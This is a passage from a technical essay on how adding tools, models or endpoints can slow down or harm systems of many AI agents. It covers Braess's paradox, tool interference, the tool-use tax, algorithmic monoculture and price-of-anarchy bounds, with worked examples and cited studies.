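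When one group learned up to five times as fast as the other, total travel time stayed about the same, but the faster learners had shorter journeys. This gap appeared after the link opened and did not close. Something similar could happen if two companies shared a set of tools and one company's router updated its delay estimates every few seconds and the other's only once a day. The average delay across both companies would not show the difference.

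Michailidis and colleagues also modelled part of the Amsterdam metro, where the equilibrium is efficient and the paradox does not arise. Agents with equal learning rates eventually reached that equilibrium but lost time before reaching it. After a hypothetical new connection opened, some groups with unequal learning rates never reached the equilibrium. Adding an option can therefore leave learning agents in an inefficient state even on a network where the theory predicts no loss.

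### Agents that follow the crowd

Some agents may not compare delays. For example, a registry that ranks tools by popularity could lead agents to pick whatever most others use. *Games with Rational and Herding Players* (Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses large populations in which some players choose their best option and the others copy the most common choice, even if it serves them badly.

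Suppose that in the converter workflow, twelve of the eighteen agents always take the most popular route and the other six take the fastest. Before the converter is added, the twelve use the search tool and a private summariser, and the six use a private crawler and the shared summariser. The six switch to the converter as soon as it is added. The twelve may keep their route, since it is still the most popular, or a new default setting may move them all to the converter.

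| Situation | Seconds for the twelve followers | Seconds for the other six | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No converter | 330 | 270 | 310 |
| Converter added, followers stay | 390 | 240 | 340 |
| Converter added, followers move to it | 360 | 360 | 360 |

Either outcome with the converter can last. If the followers stay on their old route, the six save 30 seconds and the followers lose 60, so the paradox does not occur in the strict sense. If the followers move, every agent is slower than before, so it does. Whether the converter produces the paradox therefore depends on where the agents start.

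Vyas and colleagues found that the paradox still occurs when players herd, or follow the crowd. In their traffic example, it occurs under a wider range of conditions than the standard theory predicts. But they also found cases in which a new link helps if many players herd and a planner can influence which route the crowd takes. The gains are larger when more players herd or there is less congestion. If nobody can influence the crowd's route, the same link may do harm.

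An operator could steer agents by setting a default route or by changing the order in which a registry lists its tools. Steering would not remove the slowdown in the example above, because both outcomes with the converter are slower on average than the workflow without it.

### Agents that know neither costs nor routes

In the laboratory games with a bridge, players know every route and how its cost depends on the number of users. The agents in the experiment by Goodyear and colleagues even received the formulas. Deployed agents rarely have this information. A deployed agent usually sees a list of tools with short descriptions, and it may not know how many other agents use them or which tools share capacity. One could object that agents with so little information would never find the equilibrium.

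In principle, agents can get close to the worse outcome without knowing the routes' payoffs in advance. Goodyear and colleagues also ran the bridge game with EXP3, a simple learning algorithm that receives only the payoff of the route it has just taken and gradually favors routes that have given high payoffs. Over 40 rounds, an average of 13.81 of the 18 copies of EXP3 took the bridge, which is enough to make every copy slower than it would be in an even split without the bridge. A second algorithm, which also received the payoffs the other routes would have given, averaged 13.87, so the extra information made almost no difference.

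Experiments with people gave similar results. In half of the groups in the four-route experiment, players saw only the cost and the number of users on their own route after each round. Their choices also converged to the equilibrium, although their instructions had explained the network and its cost functions. Bittihn (2020) found in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* that simulated drivers can reach the equilibrium using only information from their own past journeys.

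Among the language-model agents, those that saw only their own choices came closer to equilibrium than those that saw everyone's. But the formats that reported regret to agents needed a game program that could calculate the delay on routes the agent had not taken, and few tools report similar information. An operator could approximate it by showing agents the current expected delay on every route. In the converter workflow, this would make the converter look better even when all the agents were already using it, so it could help bring about the paradox.

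The objection is stronger when applied to memory. EXP3 played 40 rounds against the same opponents with the same payoffs. Many deployed agents start each task with no record of earlier delays, and their tools and load may change before they learn much. Their choice of route then depends on their instructions, the tool descriptions and the model's training, so the number using the converter would not respond to rising delays.

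Agents that don't learn avoid the worse outcome only if they overlook the converter. If its description calls it the fastest way to finish the task, all eighteen may choose it on the first day, and each would then need 360 seconds. Even if they started comparing delays, they would have no reason to switch, because this state is also the equilibrium.

Learning can also take place outside the agents. Routing software that records delays and sends more calls to the faster option works much like EXP3. So does a development team that tries the converter with its own agent, sees the time fall and makes the converter the default. If each of eighteen teams did this in turn, the workflow would reach the slower equilibrium over several software releases without any agent needing to remember anything.

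These are inferences from the games. No experiment seems to have given language-model agents a bridge between real tools and let them discover the delays themselves.

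## Other reasons an added tool or model can do harm

Braess's paradox is only one possible cause when agents get slower or less accurate after a new tool goes live. The converter saves a lone agent 200 seconds and does harm only when many agents use it, but other tools can harm an agent working alone. If a lone agent on an idle system does worse with a new tool, congestion can't be the cause.

Other harms depend on many users choosing separately, as the paradox does, but they come from shared mistakes or lost information instead of queues, so faster servers would not fix them.

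### Tools that interfere with one another

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to describe tools to a language model and call them. A developer publishes a set of tools as an MCP server, and users can connect it to agents that other people built. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) uses the term *tool-space interference* for cases where tools that are reasonable on their own make an agent less effective when combined. The agent may take more steps, use more tokens, recover badly from errors or fail the task.

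One example is Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one agent directs several specialists. It can already work with the code-hosting site GitHub through a web browser or a command line, and GitHub's MCP server would give it a third way. The directing agent would have to choose among the three at every step. The three also don't share state, so if one specialist switches to another branch of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old branch.

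Easterbrook and Payne's *Tool-space Interference* traces the problem to how people now assemble agents. Developers who build a complete system can test its tools together and adjust any part of it, but they can't do this for tools that a user adds later.

Microsoft Research inspected 1,470 MCP servers from two public registries and found many possible sources of conflict. The names of 775 tools clashed, and 32 servers offered a tool called "search". Most servers had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256. OpenAI advises developers to give a model fewer than 20 at a time. The median tool returned 98 tokens, and the most verbose returned an average of 557,766, more than GPT-5 can read at once. These counts describe only the servers, as the researchers did not compare agents with and without a particular tool.

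Microsoft Research quotes a drop in performance of up to 85% from this effect. This matches a result in *LongFuncEval*, for which Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) padded lists of tools with irrelevant ones until they grew from about 8,000 tokens to 120,000. Accuracy fell by between 7% and 85%, depending on the model and the tasks. They also lengthened the tools' answers from 10,000 tokens to 80,000, and success at finding a fact in those answers fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by about 91% for Mistral Large.

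Those models are now old, and newer ones do much better. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with up to 1,500 irrelevant tools through seven gateways, the programs that connect an agent to its MCP servers. Four gateways put every tool's description in the prompt. The other three let the agent search for tools and show it only the ones it finds. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed.

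| Model and agent software | Full list, no added tools | Full list, 1,500 added | Search, no added tools | Search, 1,500 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | 75.3 | 65.3 | 47.5 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 86.7 | 80.7 | 71.8 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 87.2 | 83.3 | 85.1 | 85.6 |

With GPT-5.4, the extra tools lowered the score by about four percentage points when the agent saw the full list, but did not lower it when the agent searched for tools. Each gateway ran the 150 tasks only once per condition, so small differences may be due to chance.

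The effect on time was much larger. GPT-5.4's average time per task rose from 20.8 to 64.1 seconds with the full list, and from 30.1 to 38.7 seconds with search. The added tools did no work, so queues at those tools can't explain the slowdown. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to the longer prompt, which grew from about 8,300 to 233,300 tokens per turn. An operator who looked only at completion times could easily mistake this for congestion.

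Interference can also cause congestion. If many agents share a model server, one agent's cluttered tool list makes its prompts longer, which gives the server more to process and can slow down the other agents. The harm then grows with the number of agents, but unlike Braess's paradox, it occurs even with one agent.

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested this case by running one agent at a time on an otherwise idle machine. The agent saw either all 42 tools or a shorter list chosen by a small model, which averaged 2.6 tools. The shorter list raised the success rate of the weakest model, Nemotron-3-Nano, from 36.1% to 56.3% on 119 tasks. Neither Qwen3.8-27B nor Gemma 4 improved significantly. Nemotron's median time per task hardly changed, so the full list harmed it by causing more failures rather than delay.

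Better descriptions also helped. When agents wrote scripts to call the tools, adding a note on what each tool returns raised Nemotron's success rate from 16.0% to 55.5%. The machine was again idle, so more processors could not have produced this gain.

These experiments mostly measure distraction by tools irrelevant to the task. Zheng and colleagues removed any added tool that overlapped with the task, so we can infer little from their results about conflicts like the one in the GitHub example, where every tool is useful but combining them causes trouble.

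An operator can test for interference by running a single agent on an idle system with and without the new tool. If the agent does better without it, the tool interferes with the other tools. The converter would pass this test, since a single agent does better with it.

### The cost of calling a tool

Even a single tool can lower accuracy, because the agent has to decide when to call it, write the call in a fixed format and use the result. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, call this loss the *tool-use tax*. They tested three models on school mathematics problems and on questions that require facts from several passages, after adding related but unhelpful text to both. For the mathematics problems, the agents' only tool was a calculator.

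Without tools, GPT-4.1-mini solved 90.7% of the mathematics problems by reasoning step by step. With the calculator it solved 76.6%. To find out where the loss came from, Zhang and colleagues introduced tool use in three steps:

- The model had to follow the tool-calling format but had no tools. Accuracy fell to 86.8%.
- It could call the calculator, but each call returned only a placeholder. Accuracy fell to 48.8%.
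- The calculator returned real results. Accuracy rose to 76.6%.

The changes add up to the total loss in percentage points:

−4.0 − 37.9 + 27.8 = −14.1.

The calculator helped, but mostly with problems that the model could already solve. Of the 780 problems that the agent solved with real results but failed with placeholders, the model solved 744 without tools. The gain from the calculator therefore mostly made up for losses that tool calling had caused.

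The middle step probably overstates how much the calling procedure hurts performance, because an agent that expects a number and receives a placeholder may fail in a way it would not with a working calculator. The overall loss of 14.1 points is the same however it is divided.

On the mathematics problems, the small model Qwen3-4B lost 33.4 points and Qwen3-32B lost 15.6. No model lost more than 2.5 points on the questions about passages. A mathematics problem takes several steps in order, so an error in one call can make all the later steps wrong.

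Part of the loss came from agents that stopped too early. Zhang and colleagues trained a small program to decide whether an agent about to answer should first take another step with its tools. Together with an instruction to check each calculation, the program raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.6% to 74.9% and closed about three quarters of the gap. The same combination closed only about 5% of the gap for GPT-4.1-mini.

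All three models are well behind the best of 2026, and the tax may be much smaller for stronger models. The experiment also compared having tools with having none, so it does not measure the effect of adding one more tool to an agent that already has several. The tax is easy to distinguish from the paradox because it lowers accuracy however fast the tool responds. It can be detected by comparing the same model's accuracy on the same tasks with the tool switched on and off.

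### Teams of agents

Developers also add sub-agents, which can help or hurt depending on whether the work divides well. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and pooled their results. In the other three, they reported to a coordinator, debated as equals, or did some of both. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, 180 of them on the first four benchmarks in the table.

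| Benchmark | Single agent's score (%) | Relative change with a team (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +57 to +81 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | −70 to −39 |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9 | −11 to +6 |
| Web research | 31.8 | −35 to +9 |
| Software repair | 52.2 | −15 to −2 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | −19 to +2 |

The largest gain was in financial analysis, where the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the largest loss was in planning, where it fell from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change across all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%.

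Kim and colleagues gave every system the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so each member of a team could take fewer steps than a single agent. Dividing the work improved results in financial analysis. One agent could read regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third could examine its operations, and a coordinator combined their findings.

The steps in each planning task have to be done in order. To build a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts the wall. In a team with a coordinator, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful, and the messages among the agents used up the shared budget.

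Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents tend to do harm once a single agent scores above about 45%. This threshold is only a rough guide. Their statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it, and on the command-line tasks a coordinator lowered the score by 19% even though a single agent scored 34.4%, well below that threshold. The last two benchmarks in the table used only 20 tasks for each combination.

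Coordination overhead appears even when one team runs one task on an idle system, and first shows up in failed tasks. Part of the loss comes from dividing a fixed token budget, so a bigger budget might reduce the overhead, but faster tools would not. Some of the losses in *Worse Together*, where each user had a separate agent, were also coordination failures.

### When everyone relies on the same model

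The harms described so far would show up in a test with one agent or one team. A shared model can pass that test and still do harm once everyone uses it, because its users all make the same mistakes. Researchers call this reliance on one model *algorithmic monoculture*. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that a more accurate model can leave every user worse off, and they compare the result to Braess's paradox.

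They consider two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or a model that both firms can buy. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. The two firms' evaluators make independent errors, but the model gives both firms the same ranking.

A small example with invented numbers shows how both can lose. Suppose there are three candidates and only one is good. The table shows how often each kind of ranking puts the good candidate in each position.

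| Ranking | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's own evaluator | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Shared model | 70% | 15% | 15% |

If each firm uses its own evaluator, the firm that hires first finds the good candidate 60% of the time. When it misses, the other firm must choose between the good candidate and one other. It chooses correctly 70% of the time, because its evaluator ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time and second 20% of the time, and in half of those second-place cases the first firm has already hired the person ranked above. Together, the firms find the good candidate with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88.

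If both firms use the model, they hire the top two people on the same list and find the good candidate with probability 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85. The model makes fewer mistakes, but when the first firm makes one, the second has to choose from the same faulty list and finds the good candidate only half of the time.

| Rankings in use | Firm A hires the good candidate | Firm B does | Either does |
|---|---|---|---|
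| Both use their own evaluators | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| A uses the model, B its own evaluator | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| Both use the model | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Firm A does better with the model whatever firm B does. Its chance rises from 44% to 50.5% if B uses its own evaluator, and from 40.5% to 42.5% if B uses the model. The same is true for B, so both adopt the model and end up at 42.5%, below the 44% they had before it existed. As in the converter workflow, the first to adopt gains at first and ends up worse off only when the other follows.

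Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, such a case exists however accurate the firms' evaluators are. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm that hires after its rival must do better when the rival used a less accurate ranking. Some common models of ranking errors always satisfy both conditions, but under another, the Plackett–Luce model, sharing a list does no harm.

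The model must also be only moderately better than the evaluators. If it put the good candidate first 80% of the time and second 10%, the firms would find that person 90% of the time and both would gain. The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated are small. In one example with three candidates, the total value of the people hired was about 4% lower with the model. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551.

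Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) bounded this loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. For values instead of costs, the price of anarchy is the highest total the firms could reach divided by their total at equilibrium. In the small case, the total is highest when only one firm uses the model, so the price of anarchy is 0.91/0.85, or about 1.07. They proved that it is at most 2 for any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings, provided that two conditions hold. No candidate can have a negative value, and each ranking must be at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever it puts the rest.

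The proof compares the equilibrium with the best possible outcome. At equilibrium, firms that hire earlier would already have taken some of the people hired in the best outcome. If those people account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium total is at least half of it, because it includes them. Otherwise, more than half of the best total would still be available to the firms when their turns came. Each firm could then expect at least its part of that value if it alone switched to the ranking it uses in the best outcome. No firm gains by switching at equilibrium, so together the firms must already be getting more than half of the best total.

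Because the firms can always keep their old rankings when a new model arrives, the bound also means that a new model can't cut their total by more than half. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example that approaches this limit as the number of firms grows. Every firm uses a ranking that reliably finds the best candidate and orders the rest at random, although another ranking would also have found a second candidate who is almost as good. If rankings can be systematically wrong about who is better, the price of anarchy can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

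Monoculture leaves response times unchanged, so to detect it an operator would have to measure the quality of the results across all users. Adding processors for the model would not help, but using models that make different mistakes would. If each firm in the small case had its own model, as accurate as the shared one but with independent errors, the two firms would find the good candidate about 93% of the time.

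### A model that empties a forum

A model can also do harm by drawing people away from the source it learns from. Programmers answer one another's questions on forums such as Stack Overflow, which become more useful as more people take part. If they ask a model instead, the forums become less useful and the model has fewer new answers to train on. *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this process.

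In each round, a share p of users asks the AI model and the rest ask the forum. The AI model's value to a user, V, falls with every round since its last training. The forum's value, F, falls as p rises. The share that chooses the AI model in the next round is

e^(βV) / (e^(βV) + e^(βF)),

where β measures how strongly users respond to a difference in value. The company that owns the AI model chooses when to retrain it. It earns money from each user but pays for every training, so it may let the model become outdated.

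In Example 1 of the paper, the AI model is worth 3 just after training, and its value halves each round. The forum is worth 1 − p, β is 1, and everyone starts with the AI model. Without the model, everyone would use the forum and receive 1 in every round. The table, calculated from these formulas, shows what happens if the company trains the model only once. The totals are averages per user.

| Round | Share using the AI model | Value of the AI model | Value of the forum | Total so far | Total without the AI model |
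|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 95% | 1.50 | 0.05 | 4.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 81% | 0.75 | 0.19 | 5.1 | 3 |
| 6 | 42% | 0.09 | 0.58 | 6.2 | 6 |
| 7 | 38% | 0.05 | 0.62 | 6.6 | 7 |
| 20 | 34% | 0.00 | 0.66 | 12.2 | 20 |

From the third round on, every user receives less than 1, whichever option they choose. But Taitler and Ben-Porat measure harm by total value over time, so the early gains offset the later losses until round seven, when the total falls behind. Braess's paradox compares two settled states, so early gains don't count.

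The harm in Example 1 comes from the company never retraining its model. The company's most profitable plan over the 20 rounds would be to train the model seven times, and users would then be better off than with the forum alone. Taitler and Ben-Porat proved that in other cases the most profitable plan does harm users, and that the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

Some users in the example keep choosing an outdated model because the formula always assigns some people to the worse option. The harm would remain even if everyone always chose the option with the higher value in the last round. Nobody would ever return to the forum, because an empty forum is worth nothing and an outdated model is still worth a little. Each user's total would stay below 6, compared with 20 without the AI model.

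No user could escape this state alone. But if all of them returned to the forum after the model had become outdated, none would want to leave again. By contrast, if agents agreed to give up the converter, some would want to go back to using it.

An operator would see this harm build up over time while response times stayed the same. Training on fresh data would help, but faster servers would not.

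### The Downs–Thomson paradox

The Downs–Thomson paradox does involve delay, but it needs an option that gets faster as more people use it. A road slows down as more people drive, while a railway can run more trains as more people ride, which shortens the wait. Commuters divide between the two until both journeys take the same time. If the city then widens the road, some passengers start to drive, the railway runs fewer trains, and both journeys can end up longer than before. In the earlier example of two model endpoints, the one that relied on its cache corresponds to the railway, so speeding up the other endpoint by 20 seconds slowed everyone down, even without a bridge option.

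The remedy is to improve the option that benefits from use. If the operator instead makes the cached endpoint 20 seconds faster, agents move towards it and everyone's wait falls from 160 seconds to 120. Adding capacity at the other endpoint does harm at first but helps if the operator adds enough. If the operator cuts the delay that load adds there by a tenth, everyone's wait rises to 175 seconds. If the operator halves that delay, all the agents move there and wait 140 seconds.

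### Telling the harms apart

Extra capacity also helps against Braess's paradox if it is added to the tools that slow down. If the developer doubled the capacity of the shared tools in the converter workflow, each would take 5 seconds per agent instead of 10, and the eighteen agents would need 255 seconds without the converter and 180 with it. The converter stops doing harm once the delay per agent falls below about 7.8 seconds.

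In the table, adoption means the number of separate users or agents that use the new or improved option, and capacity means more or faster servers. Two harms can occur together, so even if a lone agent does worse with a new tool, the paradox may still occur at higher load.

| Harm | Does it appear with one agent on an idle system? | Does it grow with adoption? | Does it vanish when capacity is added? |
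|---|---|---|---|
| Braess's paradox | No | Yes, often after an early gain | Yes, with enough at the shared tools that slow down |
| Tool-space interference | Yes | Only if long prompts slow a shared server | No, but shorter lists and better descriptions help |
| Tool-use tax | Yes | No | No |
| Coordination overhead | Yes, with one team | No | No, though a larger token budget may help |
| Algorithmic monoculture | No | Yes, after an early gain | No, but independent errors help |
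| A model that empties a forum | No | Yes, over time | No, but retraining on fresh data helps |
| Downs–Thomson paradox | No | Yes, as users leave the option that needs them | Only with enough, or in the right place |

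## How large and how common the loss is

The converter makes every task take 20% longer with 18 agents and a third longer with 21. A third is also the most a new tool can add to task times when many small agents have the same options and delays rise linearly with load.

### Limits on the loss

*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proves that the price of anarchy, the ratio of the total delay at equilibrium to the lowest total a planner could achieve, is at most 4/3 if delays are linear. *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) explains why this bound also limits the paradox. A planner can leave a new option unused, so the planner's best total is no higher than the old equilibrium total. The new equilibrium total is at most 4/3 of the planner's best, and therefore at most 4/3 of the old equilibrium total.

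The number itself comes from a short calculation. Suppose a resource takes ax + b seconds at load x, and has load x at equilibrium and load y under the planner. At equilibrium every agent is already on a fastest route. If delays stayed fixed at their equilibrium values, moving agents to the planner's routes could not lower the total. The planner can gain only because some resources speed up when they lose load, and on one resource this gain is

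y(ax + b) − y(ay + b) = ay(x − y).

The gain is largest when y is half of x, where it equals ax²/4. This is at most a quarter of the resource's equilibrium total, x(ax + b). The planner therefore saves at most a quarter overall, so the equilibrium total is at most 4/3 of the planner's.

One group of agents can still lose much more than a third, because the limit applies to the total. When the research agents moved to the billing agents' pool in the earlier example, the billing agents' wait doubled from 50 seconds to 100. The total for both groups rose from 7,500 agent-seconds to 10,000, a ratio of exactly 4/3. When there are only a few agents and each one noticeably slows a resource, the price of anarchy can reach 2.5, even with linear delays.

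Losses can be larger when delays rise more steeply with use. *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* (Roughgarden, 2002) gives the limit on the loss for several kinds of delay. The table compares these limits with the loss in a simple version of the converter workflow. In this version, each private step takes 1 minute, and a shared tool takes xᵖ minutes when a share x of the agents uses it. Every agent needs 1 + 1/2ᵖ minutes without the converter and 2 minutes with it.

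| Delay at a shared tool grows with | Highest possible price of anarchy | New time divided by old time in the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Load (p = 1) | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Load squared (p = 2) | 1.63 | 1.60 |
| Load cubed (p = 3) | 1.90 | 1.78 |
| Load to the fourth power (p = 4) | 2.15 | 1.88 |

The last column approaches 2 as p grows but never reaches it. Lin, Roughgarden and colleagues proved in *Stronger Bounds on Braess's Paradox and the Maximum Latency of Selfish Routing* that if all traffic has the same start and finish, adding one link can at most double the delay, however steeply delays rise. Adding k links can multiply the delay by at most k + 1.

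Roughgarden describes networks that reach this limit for every k. His example with two links can be translated into a workflow with 1,200 agents and four shared tools, A to D. Each tool responds instantly with up to 400 users and then slows steadily. With 600 users, A and D take 2 minutes each, and B and C take 1 minute each. The agents have three routes, each with a private step that takes 1 minute:

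- tool A, then a private step;
- tool B, a private step, then tool C;
- a private step, then tool D.

With 400 agents on each route, everyone finishes in 1 minute. The developer then adds two instant converters, one from A to C and one from B to D. The workflow settles with 600 agents on each of the two new routes, and everyone needs 3 minutes, although the load on each tool has risen by only half. The loss is so large because the tools were already at the end of their flat range. A model server with a nearly full batch might be in the same position.

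Adding converters does not always raise the limit. Ten converters that all start from the output of the same search tool count as one link, so together they can at most double the delay.

Systems with two kinds of task have no such protection. Roughgarden describes networks with two groups of users in which one added link raises the groups' delays to roughly successive Fibonacci numbers, which grow exponentially with the size of the network. These examples need delays that rise very steeply with traffic. With linear delays, the two groups' total delay still cannot rise by more than a third.

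### Endpoints near capacity

For standard queues, Roughgarden found that the highest possible price of anarchy is

½ × [1 + √(u/(u − R))],

where R is the total rate of requests in the whole system and u is the capacity of its smallest server. If R is half of u, the limit is about 1.2. It is about 2.1 at 90% and 5.5 at 99%, and it grows without bound as R approaches u.

The formula applies only if the smallest server could handle all the traffic alone, which is rarely true of a busy system. It gives no limit for the earlier example with two queues, where 16 requests arrived per second and each queue could complete only 10.

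Lin and colleagues' result, that one new link can at most double the delay, holds even near capacity if all requests have the same options and each is small. Doubling matters more when the delay is already long. A 2-second workflow could slow to at most 4 seconds, while one that already takes a minute because of queues could slow to two minutes. The result does not cover large operators like those in Kameda's two-server example.

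Roughgarden and Tardos also proved that the total delay at equilibrium is never more than the lowest total a planner could achieve with twice as much traffic. If every step is a standard queue, doubling the capacity of every server therefore removes any loss the paradox causes. If some steps have fixed delays, the guarantee requires halving those delays too.

### How often the paradox should occur

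These limits describe the worst case, which may be rare. In *The Prevalence of Braess' Paradox*, Steinberg and Zangwill (1983) derived conditions under which a new route slows traffic in a general road network. They concluded that the paradox is "about as likely to occur as not occur". According to Nagurney and Nagurney, Steinberg and Zangwill assumed that the delay on each road depends only on that road's traffic and rises linearly with it.

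Other estimates are much lower. Zverovich (2018), in *The Likelihood of Braess' Paradox in Traffic Networks*, drew random delays for Braess's own network and checked whether the cross link would do harm at any level of traffic. With delays resembling those of British motorways and main roads, the link did harm in 6% of cases. Most other distributions gave 10% or less, and the highest gave 14%.

Zverovich's conditions help explain why the estimates differ so much. A road's slope is how fast its delay rises with traffic. The first condition is that the product of the slopes is greater for the two roads the cross link joins than for the two it bypasses. This is true half of the time if all four slopes are drawn independently from the same distribution. The other two conditions concern travel times on empty roads, and they always hold if the new route is the fastest for a lone driver.

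By this reasoning, a cross link that saves a lone driver time has a one in two chance of doing harm at some level of traffic. Steinberg and Zangwill found the same proportion for general networks. Zverovich's 6% figure is low mainly because few random cross links save a lone driver time. With the road-like delays, only about one in twenty does, because the new route has three links and each old route has two.

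Developers usually add a converter because it makes a single agent faster, rather than at random, so one half is a better starting point for a bridge option than 6%. Even one half is too low for the converter workflow, where some range of demand always produces a loss. The private steps that the converter bypasses do not slow down under load, so the condition on slopes holds however gently the shared tools slow down.

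In *Hierarchical Traffic Networks*, Moreira and Zverovich (2026) gave each road in Braess's network a class, such as motorway or local road. Roads in lower classes were slower when empty and slowed down more under traffic. Across 35 combinations of distributions in their main comparison, the paradox occurred in less than 1% of random networks. They proved that it cannot occur if both disadvantages grow by the same factor from one class to the next. They warn that their percentages do not estimate how common the paradox is on real roads.

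The paradox needs the opposite pattern, where the bypassed links are slow even when empty but barely slower under load. Agent systems can easily have this pattern. For example, a small model on a company's own machine may always be slow but never crowded, while a shared endpoint is fast until many agents use it.

### Large random networks

Valiant and Roughgarden (2006) studied the paradox in large networks with random links and random linear delays. They proved that as the network grows, it becomes almost certain that at some level of traffic, removing some set of links would shorten every journey by a constant factor. *Braess's Paradox in Expanders*, by Chung, Young and Zhao, extends this result to networks with far fewer links, as long as every group of junctions has many neighbours outside the group.

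In these networks, most of the delay is near the start and the finish. Traffic can cross the middle with almost no delay because it has so many paths to choose from, so the middle works like Braess's cross link. Removing the right links would force traffic to stay on separate routes.

The result is weaker than it may sound. The traffic level can be chosen to suit the network, and the set of links to remove may be very large, whereas a developer usually wants to know the effect of one new tool at the current load. The theorem also describes what happens as the network grows without limit. In the version by Valiant and Roughgarden, a network of 10,000 junctions would need well over 100 links at each junction.

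Most tool menus are very different from this. Chu and colleagues note that gateways usually choose a provider only after the agent has chosen a type of tool, so they choose from a short list. The paradox usually cannot occur with such lists, or in workflows that let agents combine any tool from each stage.

Language models may also make missing combinations less common, because a model can often rewrite one tool's output to suit the next without a separate converter. Bridges are still possible where permissions, file formats or slow transfers keep tools apart, and tools that share capacity in hidden ways could make the network more complex than the menu suggests.

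The road models assume that delays on consecutive roads add up, and this assumption does fit agents well. *SPORK* (2026), a paper on speeding up agents, reports that only 15% to 25% of tool calls on two benchmarks could run at the same time as the call before them. Most of an agent's tool delays therefore add up.

### Evidence from road closures

The best-known real-world evidence for the paradox comes from cities where traffic improved after a road was closed. Nagurney and Nagurney describe several of these cases but give no travel times, and they note that many of the accounts come from the popular press.

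The Stuttgart case comes from Knödel, whose seminar had prompted Braess's work. According to Nagurney and Nagurney, a new street made congestion in the city centre worse, and traffic improved after the authorities closed it. Moreira and Zverovich cite a 1970 account by Murchland, in which road investments failed to bring the expected improvement until the city closed a cross street. The paradox requires traffic to get worse after a road is added, which only the first account reports. In the second, the closure helped, but it is unclear whether the investments had done any harm.

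New York's transportation commissioner closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990. Many people expected a huge traffic jam, but traffic improved. The *New York Times* suggested Braess's paradox as an explanation. However, Earth Day fell on a Sunday that year, and drivers who expected a jam may have stayed at home. A single day is also too short to show where traffic would settle. In 2009 the city turned part of Broadway into a pedestrian plaza, and traffic improved in some places, but that doesn't show whether drivers gained overall.

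Seoul closed one of its three main traffic tunnels for maintenance in 1999, and traffic again improved. The city later demolished the motorway covering the Cheonggyecheon, a stream in the city centre, and traffic reportedly improved then too. But Seoul also reformed its bus system at about the same time. Some people may have switched from driving to taking the bus, which could have made journeys faster for the remaining drivers even if the motorway had been useful.

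A transport modeller makes a similar point in Veitch Lister's *Braess's paradox and generated traffic comparing apples and oranges*. When a road closes, people may travel at another time, take public transport or go somewhere else, whereas in Braess's paradox the same drivers make the same journeys before and after the change. To show that the paradox had occurred, a city would need to measure whole journeys and either keep demand constant or correct for changes in it.

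The same article argues that Braess's example is contrived because the delay on its narrow roads rises ten times as fast as on its wide ones, whereas the modeller would expect a factor of two or three. It also describes the range of traffic that produces the paradox as very narrow. But a smaller factor widens this range. With a factor of three and everything else unchanged, the cross link does harm at flows from 8 to 40, compared with about 2.6 to 8.9 in the original, and the largest possible loss falls from 23% to 14%. The paradox could therefore be milder on more realistic roads without being less common.

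Firmer evidence comes from outside road traffic. Moreira and Zverovich cite a 2022 study in which Schäfer and colleagues produced the paradox in a small laboratory power grid. The study's simulations also showed that planned extensions to Germany's high-voltage grid could cause it. Changes in driver behaviour, such as staying at home, cannot explain the laboratory result because electric current follows physical laws.

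### Deployed agent systems

Researchers do not seem to have documented a deployed agent system in which a new tool, endpoint or fallback slowed down every user. Providers' incident reports or status pages could contain an unrecognised case. Chu and colleagues cite reports of tool servers failing under stress because of timeouts, rate limits, errors in other services and mismatched data formats. A timeout or rate-limit error shows that a tool is overloaded, but not whether agents moved to it because of a new option.

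The paradox may be rare in current systems, since many of them use lists and simple stages. Waiting for tools also takes up a limited part of an agent's time, which *SPORK* puts at 16% to 37% on three benchmarks. If a new option made tool waits a third longer and changed nothing else, tasks would take only about 5% to 12% longer.

An effect of that size would be hard to detect. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research questions, the median tool call took 1.19 seconds, but one call in twenty took 70 seconds or more. If the median rose by a fifth, it would still be under 1.5 seconds, and a few slow web pages could easily hide the change.

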